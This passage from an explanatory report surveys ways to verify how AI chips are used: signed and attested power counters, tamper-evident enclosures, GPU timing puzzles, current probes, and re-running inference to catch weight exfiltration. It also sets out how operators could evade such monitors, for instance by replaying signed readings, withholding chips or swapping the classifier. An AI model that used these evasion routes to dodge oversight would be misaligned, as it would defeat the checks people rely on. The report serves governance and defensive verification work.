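Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a deployed monitor would need from the hardware. One is a protected path for reading the counters, because the monitor normally reads them through software that the operator can change. The path would begin in the chip's firmware or in an isolated part of the chip, where the operator's programs couldn't alter the values.

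The readings also have to reach the verifier unchanged, so the chip would sign them. It would use a private key that never leaves the chip to calculate a signature, which anyone with the matching public key could check. If the operator changed a reading from 600 watts to 400, the signature would no longer match. The operator could still resend last week's readings with their valid signatures, so the verifier would send a fresh random number, or nonce, for the chip to sign along with each new batch. The verifier could then detect old readings because they were signed with a different nonce.

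The monitoring software needs protection too, or the operator could swap the classifier for one that labels everything as inference. In a process called attestation, the hardware would hash the software when it starts and sign the hash, and the verifier would compare this with the hash of the approved version. If the verifier ran the classifier on its own computers, only the program that collects the readings would need attestation, but the operator would have to let the raw readings leave the site.

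These protections work only in combination. A signature shows which chip sent a reading, but the operator could have altered the reading before the chip signed it. O'Gara and colleagues make the same point about the small security modules that hold a chip's keys.

The verifier also has to know which chips exist. An operator with 1,000 chips who reports on 900 could pass every check while training on the other 100. O'Gara and colleagues warn about such selective reporting, which is one reason they want operators to be able to prove how a cluster is connected.

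### How far the hardware has come

Some parts of a secure meter already exist. Nvidia's H100 has counters for arithmetic operations and memory traffic, and circuits that encrypt data between the chip and its host. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can control and reset performance counters, which manufacturers built for finding faults and improving speed. A secure meter would count the same things without letting users reset it. O'Gara and colleagues list preventing resets and protecting the output as it leaves the chip as open research problems.

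Signing and attestation could use a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that keeps a program's data secret and stops other software from changing it. Cloud companies use these environments to protect customers' data from the companies themselves. According to O'Gara and colleagues, current versions are not secure enough against an untrusted owner who has unsupervised physical access to the chip. Monfared and colleagues report that researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's versions, and that Nvidia's is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks.

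An owner who extracted a chip's private key could sign fake readings, so the chip would also need physical protection. O'Gara and colleagues discuss enclosures that detect an intrusion and erase the keys. Existing designs mostly protect small, low-power devices, but an AI chip gives off hundreds of watts of heat that must escape through the enclosure. False alerts would also be a problem, because each could shut down a chip. If each of a datacentre's 10,000 enclosures had one every ten years, there would be nearly three a day.

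In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari judges that securely counting operations on the chip is technically plausible but has no working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

Ansari compares three designs. The first spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but each block would be physically exposed. The second puts a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure. This is easier to protect, but breaking that processor would defeat the system, and nobody has worked out how much the design would slow the chip. The third, and cheapest, adapts the existing counters.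 Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined operator and would use it at first for domestic rules, where cloud providers cooperate.

Rahman and Tajdari's monitor might be ready sooner than a secure operation counter, because it needs only protected access to readings that chips already take. O'Gara and colleagues think firmware or driver updates might be enough to add some mechanisms, which matters because factories are still making chips without them. No published work appears to have demonstrated all three guarantees on a datacentre GPU.

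Ansari also argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that an inspector would find, as in nuclear safeguards. This is more realistic, but it requires someone to inspect the chips in person.

### Timing puzzles

Monfared and colleagues asked what a verifier could learn if neither the host computer nor the GPU was trustworthy. In their scheme, the verifier sends the chip a puzzle, checks the answer and times it on the verifier's own clock. If another program is using the same part of the chip, the answer should arrive late. They built four kinds of puzzle and tested them on two Nvidia chips, an older T4 and an H100.

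The first kind uses a memory-hard function, a calculation that is difficult to do without a lot of memory. The chip tries random inputs until the function gives a result below a target, so the time depends partly on luck and can range from almost nothing to several times the average. Averaging 300 puzzles, as in the tests on the T4, still leaves an uncertainty of about 6%. Answers slowed moderately when the chip was also running TinyLlama, a language model that took up about 2 GB of memory, and slowed more with a 9 GB model.

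A verifiable delay function takes a more predictable time to run. It is a long chain of multiplications in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't speed it up. When the T4 ran 256 chains at once, the running time rose almost in proportion to their length. The function runs on the chip's general compute lanes, so it detects other work competing for those lanes and is less suited to detecting matrix work on the tensor units.

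For the tensor units, the task was matrix multiplication. The H100 had to multiply two 32,768 × 32,768 matrices, which takes about 70 trillion operations, or 0.07 seconds at the chip's peak speed. The verifier can check that A × B = C without repeating the multiplication, by picking a random list of numbers r and checking that A × (B × r) equals C × r. Doing this five times takes roughly 2,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication. Language models that used the tensor units more heavily delayed the answers more.

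The fourth puzzle, the memory test mentioned in the section on the algorithms, checks whether a block of random data is in the chip's own memory. With a 60 GB block on an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory. A 72-billion-weight model pushed part of the block out of the chip's memory, and the test detected this from the delay. Smaller programs would be harder to detect. By the paper's approximation, the delay is the displaced data divided by the speed of the link to the host, so displacing 1 GB at 64 GB a second would add only about 16 milliseconds.

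The memory test uses little power, since the verifier sends a puzzle only about once a minute on average. But the block takes up three-quarters of an H100's 80 GB. A provider that serves large models couldn't spare that much, so the test would suit chips that are supposed to be idle or running something small. The other three puzzles run continuously. In the researchers' tests, they raised power use, and the hash puzzles and delay functions noticeably slowed the language models sharing the chip.

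### Why a busy chip is weak evidence

A late answer means something else is probably using the chip, but it doesn't identify what. All the language models in the tests were running inference, so there are no training measurements for comparison. There is little reason to expect a clear difference between the two, since prefill can keep the tensor units as busy as training does, and serving can fill as much memory.

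A series of short matrix puzzles might show the optimizer update, because the tensor units are mostly idle then and should answer faster. But detecting this brief speedup would require timing finer than the update itself, which may last only tens of milliseconds, and the experiments didn't look for it.

Monfared and colleagues also did not calculate detection or false-alarm rates, so their tests don't show how often a verifier would be wrong about an unknown workload. They left the choice of thresholds to future work and describe the timings as indicators, not proof. Their tests do show clear differences between chosen cases, such as data in the chip's memory and data outside it.

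The verifier also has to know which chip produced the answer. Monfared and colleagues propose identifying the chip model from tiny rounding differences in its arithmetic, which they think would expose an answer from a different model of chip. Two H100s round the same way, so the method can't tell them apart. The researchers accept this limit, but it would be a serious gap for a verifier who wanted to know whether a particular chip was idle.

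Showing that a chip is busy would be enough if the operator had declared it idle. A verifier could also use the memory test to limit what a chip can do. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an informal online essay, proposes periodically making chips fill their memory with random data, which would erase any hidden model, and then reloading the declared one. In the essay's example, a rack of 100 chips has 19,200 GB of memory, so a hidden 1 GB model would take up 0.005% of it. The verifier would have to account for more than 99.99% of the memory, which the author thinks may be impractical.

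### Counters, probes and puzzles compared

| Method | What the verifier has to trust | What it can detect | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters on the chip | The chip's firmware, its private key and the monitoring software | Power, memory use, temperature, clock speeds and traffic to the host | Software access, on chips with the three protections |
| Current probe on the power cable | The probe and the people who guard it | Rapid changes in one chip's current | Entry to the site, and probably constant supervision |
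| Timing puzzles | That no other hardware can answer in time | Whether other work is using the chip's arithmetic units or memory | A network connection, and a share of the chip's time or memory |

The timing puzzles rely least on the operator's hardware, but nobody has shown that they can separate training from inference. The counters and the probe have done so in small experiments.

The probe's readings don't pass through the operator's software, but Gargiulo and Kulp say the verifier would still need to protect the probe from tampering. Even with a trustworthy probe, the signature check fails if someone has contaminated the reference recordings.

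Operators also have reasons to distrust a probe. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which physical measurements revealed the structure and weights of neural networks, and others in which researchers reconstructed users' text from the pattern of experts that a mixture-of-experts model used. A probe that takes ten million samples a second could be used to spy on operators. Since most of the useful signal lies below 20 kilohertz, the two sides could agree on a filter that removes everything above that, though someone would have to test how much the filtered recording still reveals.

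A verifier could also use one instrument to check another. Rahman and Tajdari found that the power counter closely followed a wall meter on an undisturbed desktop computer. In a datacentre, a verifier could compare the chips' reported power with a meter on each rack, and replayed readings would probably not match. The current probe can't do this, because it doesn't record the steady level of the current. A power meter also wouldn't reveal false readings of memory use or traffic.

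### Re-running recorded work

A verifier could avoid hardware signatures by recording a server's inputs and outputs and re-running a random sample on a trusted machine. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tested this as a defence against thieves who hide a model's weights in its answers. A model's words are chosen partly at random, but a re-run with the same random seed should give nearly the same ones, apart from small differences in rounding. The check takes fairly little compute, because the answer is already known and the trusted machine can process it all at once, like a prompt. On a model with 30 billion weights, the method cut the data a thief could hide more than 200-fold. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a version that can run after every answer while keeping the overall chance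 of a false alarm below a set limit, although it missed some very slow leaks within 250 answers. The same approach could confirm that a server's outputs came from its declared model, but *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the unexplained share at about 1% of output in current prototypes. Matching outputs don't show that the chip did nothing else, so the verifier would still need to check that the declared work accounts for the chip's time, memory or energy.
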